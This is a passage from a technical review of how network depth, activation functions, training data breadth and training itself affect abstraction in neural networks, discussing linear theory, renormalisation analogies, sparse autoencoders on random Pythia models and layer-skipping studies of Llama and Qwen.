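The researchers tested whether activation functions reduce abstraction in trained transformers by replacing the activation function in one block with one that returns its input unchanged. In DINOv3, shape abstraction after the altered block rose or stayed the same at every layer. In Gemma 4 E2B, a language model with 35 blocks, they altered the last block and measured 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs for each. The average cosine between word-pair differences rose from 0.207 to 0.242, with increases for all 18 concepts. Probes for the language of unseen words improved from 94.4% to 95.3% on average, although the French and Spanish probe got slightly worse. These results support the part of the theory about activation functions but are not evidence about depth.

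The activation function also affects the result of training. In a linear network, targets without interaction lead to perfect abstraction for any inputs. With ReLU, under some further symmetry assumptions, this holds only if ν_x is at most 1. Stronger interaction in the inputs limits the totals' abstraction even when the targets have no interaction. Networks with erf follow the linear formula much more closely.

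This offers an explanation for what Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) had found in networks with one hidden layer, in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*. With tanh, another S-shaped function, the hidden layer tended to reflect the structure of the targets. With ReLU, it retained more of the structure of the inputs, because neurons specialised in different regions of the input space. The condition on targets therefore probably matters less in ReLU networks than in linear ones, and nobody has yet worked out an exact version for deep ReLU networks.

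### Broad before fine, in time

An older theory of linear networks is also about depth and hierarchy, but it concerns the order in which a network learns things, not the order of its layers. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to output its properties, such as "can fly". Their simplest example has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The associations between items and properties separate into independent distinctions, each with a strength s (a singular value). The distinction between animals and plants is stronger than those between bird and fish or tree and flower, because it accounts for more of the data.

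The "deep" network in their theory has one hidden layer, and the "shallow" one has none. Starting from a very small value ε, the time each needs to bring a distinction to within ε of its full strength is

deep: t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

shallow: t = τ ln(s/ε)

where τ sets the unit of time. If the animal–plant distinction has a strength of 4, the bird–fish distinction has a strength of 2, and ε is 0.01, the deep network learns them at times 1.5 and 2.6. The shallow network takes 6.0 and 5.3, so it learns them at nearly the same time. The reason for the difference is that in the deep network the weights of each layer scale the changes to the other. A distinction that is already a little ahead therefore speeds up, while in the shallow network every distinction closes the same fraction of its remaining gap at each moment.

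Saxe and colleagues call the resulting sequence progressive differentiation. As a side effect, a deep network can temporarily learn false things. While it has learned what animals have in common but not how birds differ from fish, its prediction that a salmon can fly rises before falling again. Saxe and colleagues proved that this never happens in the shallow network.

In these linear networks, a hidden layer causes the network to learn broad distinctions before narrower ones, an order that is absent without the layer. The order also depends on the data, because the network learns the strongest distinctions first. In data from a branching tree, the broad distinctions are the strongest. If middle-level categories such as birds and fish differ more sharply than animals and plants do, the network learns the middle level first.

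Language models show a similar order. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) used a simplified model of training to link the theory to next-word prediction. In its example with sentences about organisms, the strongest distinction is between animals and plants, and the next is between mammals and other animals. *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) followed GPT-2 small through training and compared its predictions after different verbs. Its predictions began to differ between verbs of giving and verbs of motion about 50 training steps before they differed between verbs within either class. For two other classes, the two kinds of difference appeared at the same time.

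None of this shows an order across layers. The network that Saxe and colleagues solved has only one hidden layer, and by the end of training that layer holds both the broad and the fine distinctions. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), a transformer trained on an artificial grammar with nested word categories also learned coarser categories before finer ones in the same part of the network. The middle-level categories had emerged by step 69,000 and the finest ones by step 134,000, both in the model's word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words before the first layer processes them.

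Abstraction can fall over the course of training while still rising with depth. In the theory of shape and colour, each layer's abstraction lies between that of the inputs and that of the last hidden layer throughout training. After the overshoot, abstraction falls with time in all the hidden layers, but it still rises from each layer to the next as long as the last hidden layer remains more abstract than the inputs.

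## Depth against breadth of data in unsupervised networks

In the linear theory, the effect of depth depends on the targets, but many networks train without labels or other outside targets. For such networks, Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2026) argue that "depth alone is not enough" to produce truly abstract representations, and that the training data must also be broad. This almost contradicts Tang and colleagues, though the two groups mean different things by abstraction. The 2026 paper is a rewritten version of Orientale Caputo and Marsili's *Statistical signatures of abstraction in deep neural networks* (2024).

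Intuitively, a network trained only on handwritten 2s can use its neurons to represent slant and stroke thickness, but one that must also represent letters, shoes and frogs needs a more general way to organise what it has learned. To make this intuition precise, Orientale Caputo and colleagues use renormalisation, a method from physics that other researchers had already compared with deep learning.

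### Renormalisation as an analogy for depth

Physicists use renormalisation to work out how a system behaves at large scales. A standard example is the Ising model of a magnet, in which each spin points up or down and neighbouring spins tend to align with strength J. In a one-dimensional chain, one can remove every second spin and calculate the strength J′ that makes the remaining spins behave exactly as before:

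tanh J′ = (tanh J)²

A strength of 1 becomes 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11, and continues towards zero. Zero is a fixed point, meaning the procedure leaves it unchanged, and every finite starting strength leads to it. Materials that differ in their details can approach the same fixed point and therefore look alike at large scales.

A deep network also summarises its input repeatedly. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, made the comparison precise for restricted Boltzmann machines. These machines have a visible layer for the data and a hidden layer, with connections only between the two. Each neuron has two possible states, and training adjusts the weights until the machine generates patterns with roughly the same probabilities as the data. A deep belief network stacks several of these machines, and each learns from the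 hidden activity of the one below. Mehta and Schwab showed that a machine that fits its data perfectly corresponds to an exact step of a renormalisation method developed by the physicist Leo Kadanoff.

They also trained a network with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 neurons on simulated two-dimensional magnets. Each hidden neuron came to depend on a compact block of spins, and the blocks grew with depth. Besides depth, this pattern could also have come from the sparsity penalty on the weights, which was strong enough to prevent all-to-all connections, or from the data, since only neighbouring spins interact in the simulated magnets.

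Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, objected that renormalisation has little to do with unsupervised learning. They gave an example in which a summary preserves the free energy, a single number for the whole system, but does not determine the probabilities of individual patterns. Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, agreed that preserving the free energy is not enough. Their mapping relies on a stricter condition, which guarantees that adding the hidden neurons does not change the probability of any visible pattern. Lin and Tegmark's example violates this condition. The reply seems right, but a real Boltzmann machine meets the condition only approximately. *Neural Monte Carlo Renormalization Group* (2020) notes that Kadanoff's method meets the condition for any parameter values and uses the parameters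 to improve an estimate of the free energy, whereas a Boltzmann machine's parameters are used up in approximating the condition.

Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021) make a more basic criticism in *Towards quantifying information flows*. They argue that the mapping would hold for any hierarchical model of this kind and does not explain how networks learn, because training changes the weights while renormalisation has no comparable process. They also measured how far a layer's activity departs from the input distribution in networks with random weights. The difference rose with depth and then levelled off, as it does in Ising models under renormalisation. An untrained network can therefore resemble renormalisation in this respect.

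Direct comparisons with magnets have given mixed results. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019) found similar coarse-graining but also important differences. In *A Deep Dive into the Connections Between the Renormalization Group and Deep Learning in the Ising Model* (2023), trained layers formed the expected blocks, but their weights did not match the calculated ones.

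### Adding a broad feature and dropping a fine one

Orientale Caputo and colleagues use renormalisation differently, because each round of their procedure brings in something new. They describe a layer's activity by n features, each present (1) or absent (0), ordered from the broadest to the most detailed. What matters is how often each combination of features occurs. One round has three steps:

1. Add a broad feature. The data now cover a wider range of things, and a new feature divides them into two equal halves. It is independent of the existing features, which all move down one place.
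2. Reorganise at fixed coding cost. A combination with probability p costs −log₂ p bits to record, so rare combinations cost more. The new feature adds one bit to the average cost. To compensate, a fraction α of the probability moves to the combination with no features at all.
3. Drop the finest feature. This may also save some bits, so α takes whatever value makes the average cost the same after the round as before it.

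To see why repeating this leads to one fixed point, follow a single item. In each round it loses all its features with probability α. Otherwise a coin toss decides whether it has the new broad feature, its other features move down, and the last one drops out. After n rounds, none of its original features is left. The result depends only on the recent coin tosses and resets, so with a constant α every starting distribution ends up the same. (The paper uses a general theorem about such processes to prove that the fixed point is unique.)

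Orientale Caputo and colleagues think that depth needs breadth because of the first step. If each round only removed a feature, nothing would remain after n rounds. But this argument is about an idealised procedure, and it assumes that a deeper layer or a broader dataset amounts to another round, without deriving this from how networks train. Erdmenger and colleagues' objection to the older mapping therefore applies here too.

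It is also not obvious that a new broad feature should be independent of the old ones. If a network trained on letters is then trained on clothes, the feature that separates letters from clothes is unlikely to be independent of the features for pen strokes.

### The Hierarchical Feature Model

The fixed point is closely related to the Hierarchical Feature Model, which Xie and Marsili (2022), in *A simple probabilistic neural network for machine understanding*, had proposed earlier. Let m be the position of the most detailed feature present, or 0 if there is none. The model gives a combination s the probability

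h(s) = e^(−gm) / Z

where g sets how quickly probability falls with detail, and the normalising constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For three features and g = 1:

| Finest feature present (m) | Combinations | e^(−m) | Probability of each | Coding cost (bits) | Fixed point, probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.88 | 0.447 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.368 | 0.200 | 2.32 | 0.183 |
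| 2 | 010, 110 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 3.76 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 001, 011, 101, 111 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 5.21 | 0.050 |

Z is 1 + 0.368 + 2 × 0.135 + 4 × 0.050, or about 1.84. The last column shows the fixed point of the three-step procedure for the same g, which requires an α of 0.26. This fixed point is what remains of a Hierarchical Feature Model with infinitely many features if one keeps track of only the three broadest.

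The model is the fixed point of the reverse procedure, which zooms in on part of the data and adds a fine feature. Suppose we keep only the items with the first feature, whose total probability is 0.328. The share of these with neither of the other features is 0.200/0.328, or 0.61. A two-feature model with the same g also gives 0.61 for the combination with no features, and the other probabilities match too. Adding a suitable new feature at the bottom restores the three-feature model.

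Xie and Marsili derived the model from two premises. One is that a detailed feature should carry no information about the broader ones, which is why the four combinations in the last row are equally likely. The other is maximal relevance, which requires code lengths to vary as widely as possible for a given average length. This implies that the number of combinations should grow exponentially with their code length. In the table, each further level of detail adds 1.44 bits and, from the second level on, doubles the number of combinations.

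The first premise is incompatible with a taxonomy. If the three features were "animal", "dog" and "retriever", the model would make a retriever that is neither a dog nor an animal (001) as likely as an ordinary retriever (111). The model is hierarchical only in that it ranks features by detail, and it doesn't specify whether some features are built from others.

The second premise rests on an argument about efficient storage. Orientale Caputo and Marsili acknowledge that Xie and Marsili had not shown the model to be empirically better than any other. The premises also allow more than one version of the model. In Xie and Marsili's version, a combination with no features is as probable as one with only the broadest feature. With g = 1, both have a probability of 0.31, instead of 0.54 and 0.20.

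### Abstraction without meaning

Orientale Caputo and colleagues measure how abstract a layer is by its distance from the model. If p(s) is how often combination s occurs in the layer, the distance is

D = sum over all s of p(s) log₂ (p(s) / h(s))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to record the layer's activity with a code designed for the model. Since the neurons have no natural order, the researchers search for the order and the value of g that minimize D. They also choose which state of each neuron counts as "present" so that the layer's most common pattern has no features present.

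The measure deliberately ignores what the features mean. If a layer's combinations occur with the same frequencies whether the network has learned digits or clothes, the frequencies contain no information about which dataset it learned, so that information must be in the weights that turn combinations into images. The 2024 version tested a consequence of this by training a network on one dataset and then another, and the weights of the deeper layers changed more. Distance from the model also doesn't require named concepts, as the cosine measure for shape and colour does, or known composition rules, as the tests on synthetic data do.

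The distance can't show that features are interpretable, because it depends only on how often each of a layer's combinations occurs. If someone randomly reassigned the combinations to images while keeping their frequencies the same, the distance would not change, even though the neurons would no longer respond to anything describable.

Two useless kinds of layer also have a distance of zero. With g = 0, every combination is equally likely, so a layer of pure noise fits the model perfectly. With a very large g, nearly all the probability is on the combination with no features, so a layer stuck in one state also fits. A small distance is therefore good evidence of an organised representation only if other evidence rules out both cases.

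### Belief networks on growing mixtures of images

The main experiments used deep belief networks with ten hidden layers, trained one layer at a time without labels. The researchers first trained on 60,000 rotated and shifted copies of the digit 2. They then used all of MNIST and added FashionMNIST, the handwritten letters of EMNIST in three batches, and finally CIFAR-10, converted to black and white. They recorded 100,000 patterns of activity per layer and reported the distance per neuron for layers 5 to 9, because they could not estimate the frequencies reliably in earlier layers.

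The distance generally fell when depth and breadth increased together. At a fixed depth, however, it first fell and then rose as the data became broader. Orientale Caputo and colleagues conclude that abstraction needs both depth and breadth. The pattern was similar when they changed the order of the datasets, though the distance fell more smoothly if each new dataset resembled the earlier ones.

When the researchers trained for a million passes through the data instead of 100,000, the activity collapsed onto one or two patterns. Another network, which had learned MNIST a few digits at a time, collapsed when they added CIFAR-10. They attribute this collapse to the networks' limited capacity. Capacity might also explain why the distance rises again at a fixed depth. If so, wider layers should delay the rise.

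Depth is hard to isolate here because the layers also shrink, from 500 neurons to 5. Width also affects the measurement. With 100,000 samples, the entropy of the observed frequencies can't exceed 16.6 bits, so a wide layer whose activity is more varied than that will seem further from the model than it is. The table shows how far pure coin tosses would appear to be from the model when their true distance is zero.

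| Layer | Neurons | Possible combinations | Apparent distance of coin tosses, bits per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 1.1 billion | 0.45 |
| 6 | 25 | 34 million | 0.34 |
| 7 | 20 | 1 million | 0.17 |
| 8 | 15 | 33,000 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 10 | 1,024 | 0.00 |

Activity in trained layers is much less varied than coin tosses, so the error in the experiment should be smaller. But the error is in the same direction as the reported effect of depth, and it casts more doubt on the 2024 version, which reported a fall across all ten layers from only 60,000 samples. The error can't explain why broader data at first reduced the distance, because broader data make activity more varied, which would increase the apparent distance.

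### Autoencoders of different depths

The autoencoder experiments avoid this problem by keeping the measured layer the same size. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from them. The compressed layer always had 12 neurons, and the researchers varied the number of hidden layers on either side of it, up to seven. They treated each neuron's activation as a probability and sampled ten on-off patterns for every image. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 possible patterns, so sampling error should be small.

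Distance from the fixed point fell as the autoencoders became deeper. It also fell as the data expanded from 2s alone to transformed 2s, all digits, letters, and finally letters with clothes. These results are the better evidence for an effect of depth, although width and training changed with depth too. Each hidden layer is 60% as wide as the one before, so the encoder's last hidden layer has 471 neurons in the shallowest network and 23 in the deepest. Deeper networks started from the trained weights of shallower ones, which gave their early layers more training.

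A greater concern is that the reference distribution is close to noise. With four or more hidden layers, the best-fitting Hierarchical Feature Models had g between 0.15 and 0.5. With 12 features, such models have an average code length of 10.7 to 12.0 bits, compared with exactly 12 for coin tosses. An untrained autoencoder with small random weights would activate each neuron with probability near one half, so its patterns would resemble coin tosses and might also be very close to the model. The paper reports no comparison with an untrained network.

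Orientale Caputo and colleagues do have an argument that the patterns are not just noise. In a six-layer autoencoder trained on the broadest data, the ten most common patterns were the ten most likely under the fixed point, which would be extremely unlikely to happen by chance if all patterns were equally likely. But eight of the ten are the possible combinations of the three broadest features, with all other features absent. Independent neurons could also produce these eight if three neurons were on about half the time and the rest rarely.

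The 2024 version offers some evidence that neurons in deep layers are not independent, at least in belief networks. It compared each layer with a model that allows interactions only between pairs of neurons. This model would fit independent neurons perfectly, but its fit worsened in deeper layers.

### Breadth or just more data?

Most steps in these experiments added images as well as variety. EMNIST added 124,800 images to the 60,000 in MNIST. In the belief networks, training on each broader dataset also started from the previous stage's weights, so networks with broader data had trained for longer.

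The fairest comparison is between the transformed 2s and the full MNIST dataset, because each has 60,000 images. In the 2024 experiments, the network trained on 2s was significantly further from the model than the one trained on full MNIST. This is evidence that variety itself has an effect, though only over a narrow range. Orientale Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that their data cover a limited range, their networks have limited capacity, and they studied only static patterns of on–off neurons.

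The experiments suggest that depth and broader data can both move unsupervised networks towards a particular distribution, with no sparsity penalty that the paper mentions. This counts as growing abstraction only if one accepts the premises behind the distribution. The claim that breadth is necessary depends even more on the theory, because depth also reduced the distance to that distribution on narrow data.

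The breadth of training data could still matter for GCFF. Tang and colleagues could compare how features change across the layers of their STL-10 module and their ImageNet module, which learned from much more varied images. A difference would suggest that the breadth of the module's own training data matters. They would need embeddings from a network trained on narrower data to test whether the breadth of CLIP's training data matters too.

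## Language models: depth without training, and extra depth with it

Neither Tang and colleagues nor Orientale Caputo and colleagues compared their trained networks with untrained ones, so it is hard to tell how much of an ordering the layers would have produced before training. Research on language models fills part of this gap. One group studied an untrained language model with its layers intact, and others compared trained models with different numbers of layers.

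Language models suit the first comparison because all the layers of a model have the same width. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token, and each layer adds something to it:

h_(l+1) = h_l + a_l + m_l

Here h_l is the stream before layer *l*. The contribution a_l comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m_l comes from a small network that processes each token separately. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

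*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) describes earlier work in which researchers used features from an untrained, random one-layer image network and got results comparable to those of fully trained networks. This gave some reason to expect that a random language model would not look completely random.

### Pythia with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used five versions of each model:

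- Trained. This is the ordinary model.
- Re-randomised, embeddings kept. Random numbers replace the weights in every layer, but the embeddings and the output weights stay as they were.
- Re-randomised completely. Random numbers replace the embeddings and output weights too.
- Step 0. These are the model's actual starting weights, from before its training.
- Noise control. The layers are trained, but a token gets a fresh random vector every time it occurs, so "dog" looks different at each occurrence.

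The re-randomised versions are probably better null models than step 0. Their random weights have the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replace, which keeps the activity at a more realistic scale. Even in the completely re-randomised version, each token still has the same random embedding every time it occurs, so the layers can distinguish one word from another.

Heap and colleagues picked 100 features at random from each SAE and scored them with "fuzzing", a test the research group EleutherAI helped develop. As in the test Chen examined, a language model judges whether the marked words in a passage fit a feature's description. Here the same model also wrote the descriptions. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

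In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low. This agrees with earlier research in which the scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues retested two model sizes with SAEs trained on ten times as much text and got similar results.

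Some descriptions scored highly even though they don't seem to match their features' top passages. In one random model, a feature's top five passages all have the fragment "unted" marked, in words such as "undaunted" and "headhunted", but its description is about the token "ol" and scored 0.926. Another feature marks the name "Ethel", mostly in passages about a professional women's association. Its description is about places where people gather, "sometimes specifically for children", and scored 0.937. The model that wrote the descriptions may have based them on other passages where they made more sense, or it may have judged by cues in the marking itself, as Chen warned.

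Scores also depend on how researchers set up the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the scoring procedure for features from two language models and found that the scores did not reliably reflect stable properties of the features. This is less of a problem for Heap and colleagues, who scored all five versions in the same way, but it means that GCFF's 0.83 is not comparable with Pythia's scores.

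### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the random models to have simpler features than the trained ones, even where the scores were similar. To check, they measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. Let p_t be the share of the feature's total activation, over its top passages, that falls on token t. The token entropy is

H = −(sum over all t of p_t log₂ p_t)

A feature that responds only to "vegetables" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. An occasional second token adds little, since a feature with 90% of its activation on one token and 10% on another has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

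Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random ones it was mostly lower and did not rise. The table shows this for the largest model. It uses the 16 randomly chosen features that Heap and colleagues describe in detail for each version, two from each of eight layers, so each entropy is an average over only four features.

| Version | Score | Entropy, layers 0 and 4 | Layers 8 and 12 | Layers 16 and 20 | Layers 24 and 28 |
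|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Re-randomised completely | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Noise control | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

(The paper does not give a unit for these entropies. They are presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, since features in the noise control respond to many different tokens and would otherwise have entropies of several bits.)

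The trained and random versions have the same number of layers, the same width and the same input text. Both have features that a language model can describe, but features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens only in the trained version. By this measure, depth alone does not make features more abstract in later layers.

Heap and colleagues caution that token entropy is not a direct measure of abstraction. Features in the noise control have high entropy in every layer because they respond to unrelated words. A feature that responded to "bank" only in passages about money would have zero entropy, even though it depends on context. High entropy is better evidence of abstraction when the feature also has a good description. Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against description quality and found features that scored high on both in the trained model. In the random versions, the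 more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its description tended to be.

For example, a feature in layer 20 of the trained model responds to parts of the names of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. It has an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90. Its description mentions only parts of surnames and omits that all three are actresses, so the feature may be more abstract than its description. In layer 28 of a random model, one feature responds to the letters "duct" in both "abducted" and "conducted", regardless of the rest of the word, but this is a letter pattern rather than a concept.

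The scores alone would be misleading about what training does. Among the listed features of the trained model, the average score falls from 0.94 in layers 0 and 4 to 0.71 in layers 24 and 28. In the random model with its embeddings kept, it rises from 0.83 to 0.94. Features that respond to a single word are easy to describe, so a network can score lower as its features become more abstract. If the same is true of GCFF, its alignment scores would not show an ordering even if one existed.

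### Where the describable features come from

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why SAEs find describable features in random models. The first is that the input already has the right structure and random layers don't destroy it:

1. Suppose an input x is a sum of the directions of a few active concepts. In symbols, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero.
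2. A layer with random weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z.
3. The list z is the same as before, so the same few concepts are active. Only their directions have changed.

An SAE can therefore still find the concepts, as long as W doesn't map their directions too close together. The argument is exact only for linear layers, but the structure also survived in a small simulation with ReLU.

The second explanation is that random layers add structure of their own. Heap and colleagues fed two kinds of artificial data through a random network with one hidden layer. One was built from 512 concepts, of which about five were active at a time, and the other was pure noise. Before the data passed through the network, an SAE needed far fewer active features to reconstruct the structured data than the noise, but afterwards the difference was much smaller. A random network can evidently make noise look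 as if it consisted of a few active features.

They leave open which explanation matters more. The noise control somewhat favours the first, because its features were impossible to describe once tokens no longer had fixed vectors, even though all the layers were still there. (Those layers were trained, so this is not a clean test of what random layers add.) A further hint comes from an earlier study, cited by Heap and colleagues, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing transformers than in random ones. In text, a rare word such as "serendipitous" carries its own meaning, so a feature for the word is already a feature for a concept. But a knight fork is a pattern across several pieces that no single input symbol stands for, so a random network that only preserves its input would have no such concept to preserve.

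### Random dictionaries on a trained model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE. Their results therefore concern the reliability of the scores, not the effect of depth.

An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds. The first kept the encoder at its random starting weights, and the second did the same with the decoder. The third, called soft-frozen, let the decoder change, but every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

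| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Finding a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the ordinary one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their restricted SAEs match fully trained ones, and that current metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

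"Match" slightly overstates the result, because ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across two language models and three layers. They were also significantly better at finding concepts in 21 of the 30 comparisons and at editing in 20. The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this leaves plenty of room for learning. The encoder was also free to learn when each feature should be active, which is what the descriptions are about. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

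The criticism of reconstruction is stronger, because an SAE can reconstruct activity fairly well while missing most of the features that produced it. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, some far more common than others, four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them, including the Matryoshka SAE, recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common. The TopK SAE recovered 43%.

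Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained SAEs with completely random ones on four layers of a CLIP model. Trained features looked clearer in layers 3 and 9, but in layers 5 and 7 the difference was often hard to see. People who judge GCFF's neurons by eye could have the same difficulty.

### Skipping layers

The Pythia results show that layers need training to produce more abstract features, but not what a trained model gains from having more layers. The classical argument for depth is that each layer can build on the results of the previous ones, so a deeper model should be able to compute things that a shallower one can't. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families. It measured composition, meaning how much later layers depend on earlier ones, rather than how abstract the features are.

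Across 132 language models on a public leaderboard, models with more layers tended to perform better, even after controlling for other measures of scale. However, the gains diminish as models get deeper.

In the main experiment, they ran a prompt through Llama 3.1 70B, ran it again with one layer skipped, and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. If a layer's contribution changes from (3, 4) to (3, 1), the change has a length of 3 and the original a length of 5, so the relative change is 0.6. They took the largest change over all tokens in ten school mathematics problems, in case a layer mattered only occasionally.

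Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later layers considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it affected the prediction of the next token about as much. The late layers therefore matter, but they work mostly independently of one another. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens, skipping layers in the second half made almost no difference, apart from a few at the very top. They infer that the late layers are refining the current prediction instead of computing results the model can reuse.

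Two further measurements changed at about the same point:

- The cosine similarity between a layer's contribution and the existing stream went from negative to positive. A negative value suggests that the layer is erasing features, a positive one that it is strengthening them, and zero that it is adding something new.
- The model's prediction began to settle. A method called the logit lens applies the final readout to an earlier layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. From around the middle, these early predictions rapidly approached the final one.

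Any transformer would show some decline towards the top. Before training, every contribution has about the same length, while the residual stream keeps growing. If the contributions are at right angles to one another, the stream's length after n of them is about √n times the length of one, so the next contribution is 32% as long as the stream after 10 and 16% after 40. Late layers also have fewer layers above them through which to influence later tokens. But both effects are gradual, so they don't explain a sharp change near the middle.

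### Harder questions and the same depth

Answering "In which country was the author of *Hamlet* born?" takes two steps, or hops. If a model first identifies Shakespeare and then looks up his country, the second step has to happen in a later layer than the first. A model that works this way should use its late layers more for questions with more hops.

Csordás and colleagues measured this with a depth score, the average position of the layers weighted by their importance:

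d = (1 × e_1 + 2 × e_2 + … + L × e_L) / (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_L)

Here e_l is the effect of skipping layer *l* on later tokens. Four layers with importance 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 20/10 = 2, while four equally important layers would give 2.5. The researchers used 20 questions for each number of hops and 20 mathematics problems for each level of difficulty. The depth score did not rise with the number of hops or the level of difficulty.

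They also replaced a token's residual stream with an uninformative average at different layers, to find how deep into the network the model still uses that token. In an arithmetic problem, the numbers needed for later steps did not stay important any deeper than those needed for earlier steps. The results for a two-hop question were less clear, but the second half of the model again seemed to make little use of the earlier tokens.

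This is evidence against the idea that models devote more layers to harder problems, but it doesn't show that they never compose features. An average over all layers could easily miss one extra step in a few of them, and there were only 20 questions per level. A model may also have learned some multihop facts as single facts. Other interpretability research has found mechanisms that span several layers, and when Csordás and colleagues looked for layers that build directly on each other's output, they found some pairs, including pairs far apart.

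### A shallow model stretched out

Csordás and colleagues tested whether deeper models do anything new by comparing two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 28 layers and 1.5 billion weights and one with 48 layers and 14 billion. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's activity from the smaller model's.

Layers of the two models matched best at the same relative depth, so the middle of one corresponded to the middle of the other. If the larger model had used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, those layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

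The exact theory of linear networks has the same pattern. In its formula for abstraction, a layer's position appears only as its relative depth, l/(L + 1). With the same inputs and targets, the middle layer of a network with 9 hidden layers is as abstract as the middle layer of one with 99. Real language models are not linear, so this is only an analogy, but it shows how stretching can happen. The inputs and targets fix the two ends, and extra layers divide the distance between them.

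The result is a little less surprising given that both Qwen models start from the same tokens and end by predicting the next one, so their first layers should resemble each other, and so should their last. The larger model could still have new features, because the match only shows which layer of the smaller model gives the best prediction, and even that prediction can miss a good deal. The larger model is also wider, so some features it adds may be due to width rather than depth.

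### Effective depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked at how the turning point between building features and refining the prediction varies among Qwen 2.5 models. They call its position the effective depth and define it in three ways:

- the layer where the average cosine similarity changes from negative to positive;
- the layer where the difference between the early and final predictions falls below half its maximum;
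- the layer where the five likeliest tokens first overlap by more than 30% with the final five.

The table gives the effective depth as a share of all layers, for models trained to follow instructions, on school mathematics problems.

| Weights | Layers | Cosine similarity | Difference in prediction | Likeliest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
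| 14 billion | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Under the first definition, the share is about the same for all four models. The number of layers before the turning point grows from about 20 to 46, and the number after it grows in proportion, which fits the idea of a stretched model. Under the second and third definitions, the share is higher in the larger models than in the smallest, but depth can't fully explain this, because the models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights both have 28 layers.

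Hu and colleagues conclude that language models underuse their depth. The table supports this only under the first definition of where the useful part of a model ends. Under the third, a 64-layer model doesn't begin to settle on its most likely tokens until about layer 60, which doesn't suggest that half its layers are idle.

They also tested models trained to reason at length before answering. These models are much better at hard problems, but their effective depth was no greater than that of the models they came from. They presumably gain from writing out more steps, since each new token allows another pass through all the layers. Harder tasks did not consistently increase effective depth either. For the largest instruction-following model, the first measure was 0.69 for everyday language understanding, 0.73 for school mathematics and 0.69 for competition mathematics.

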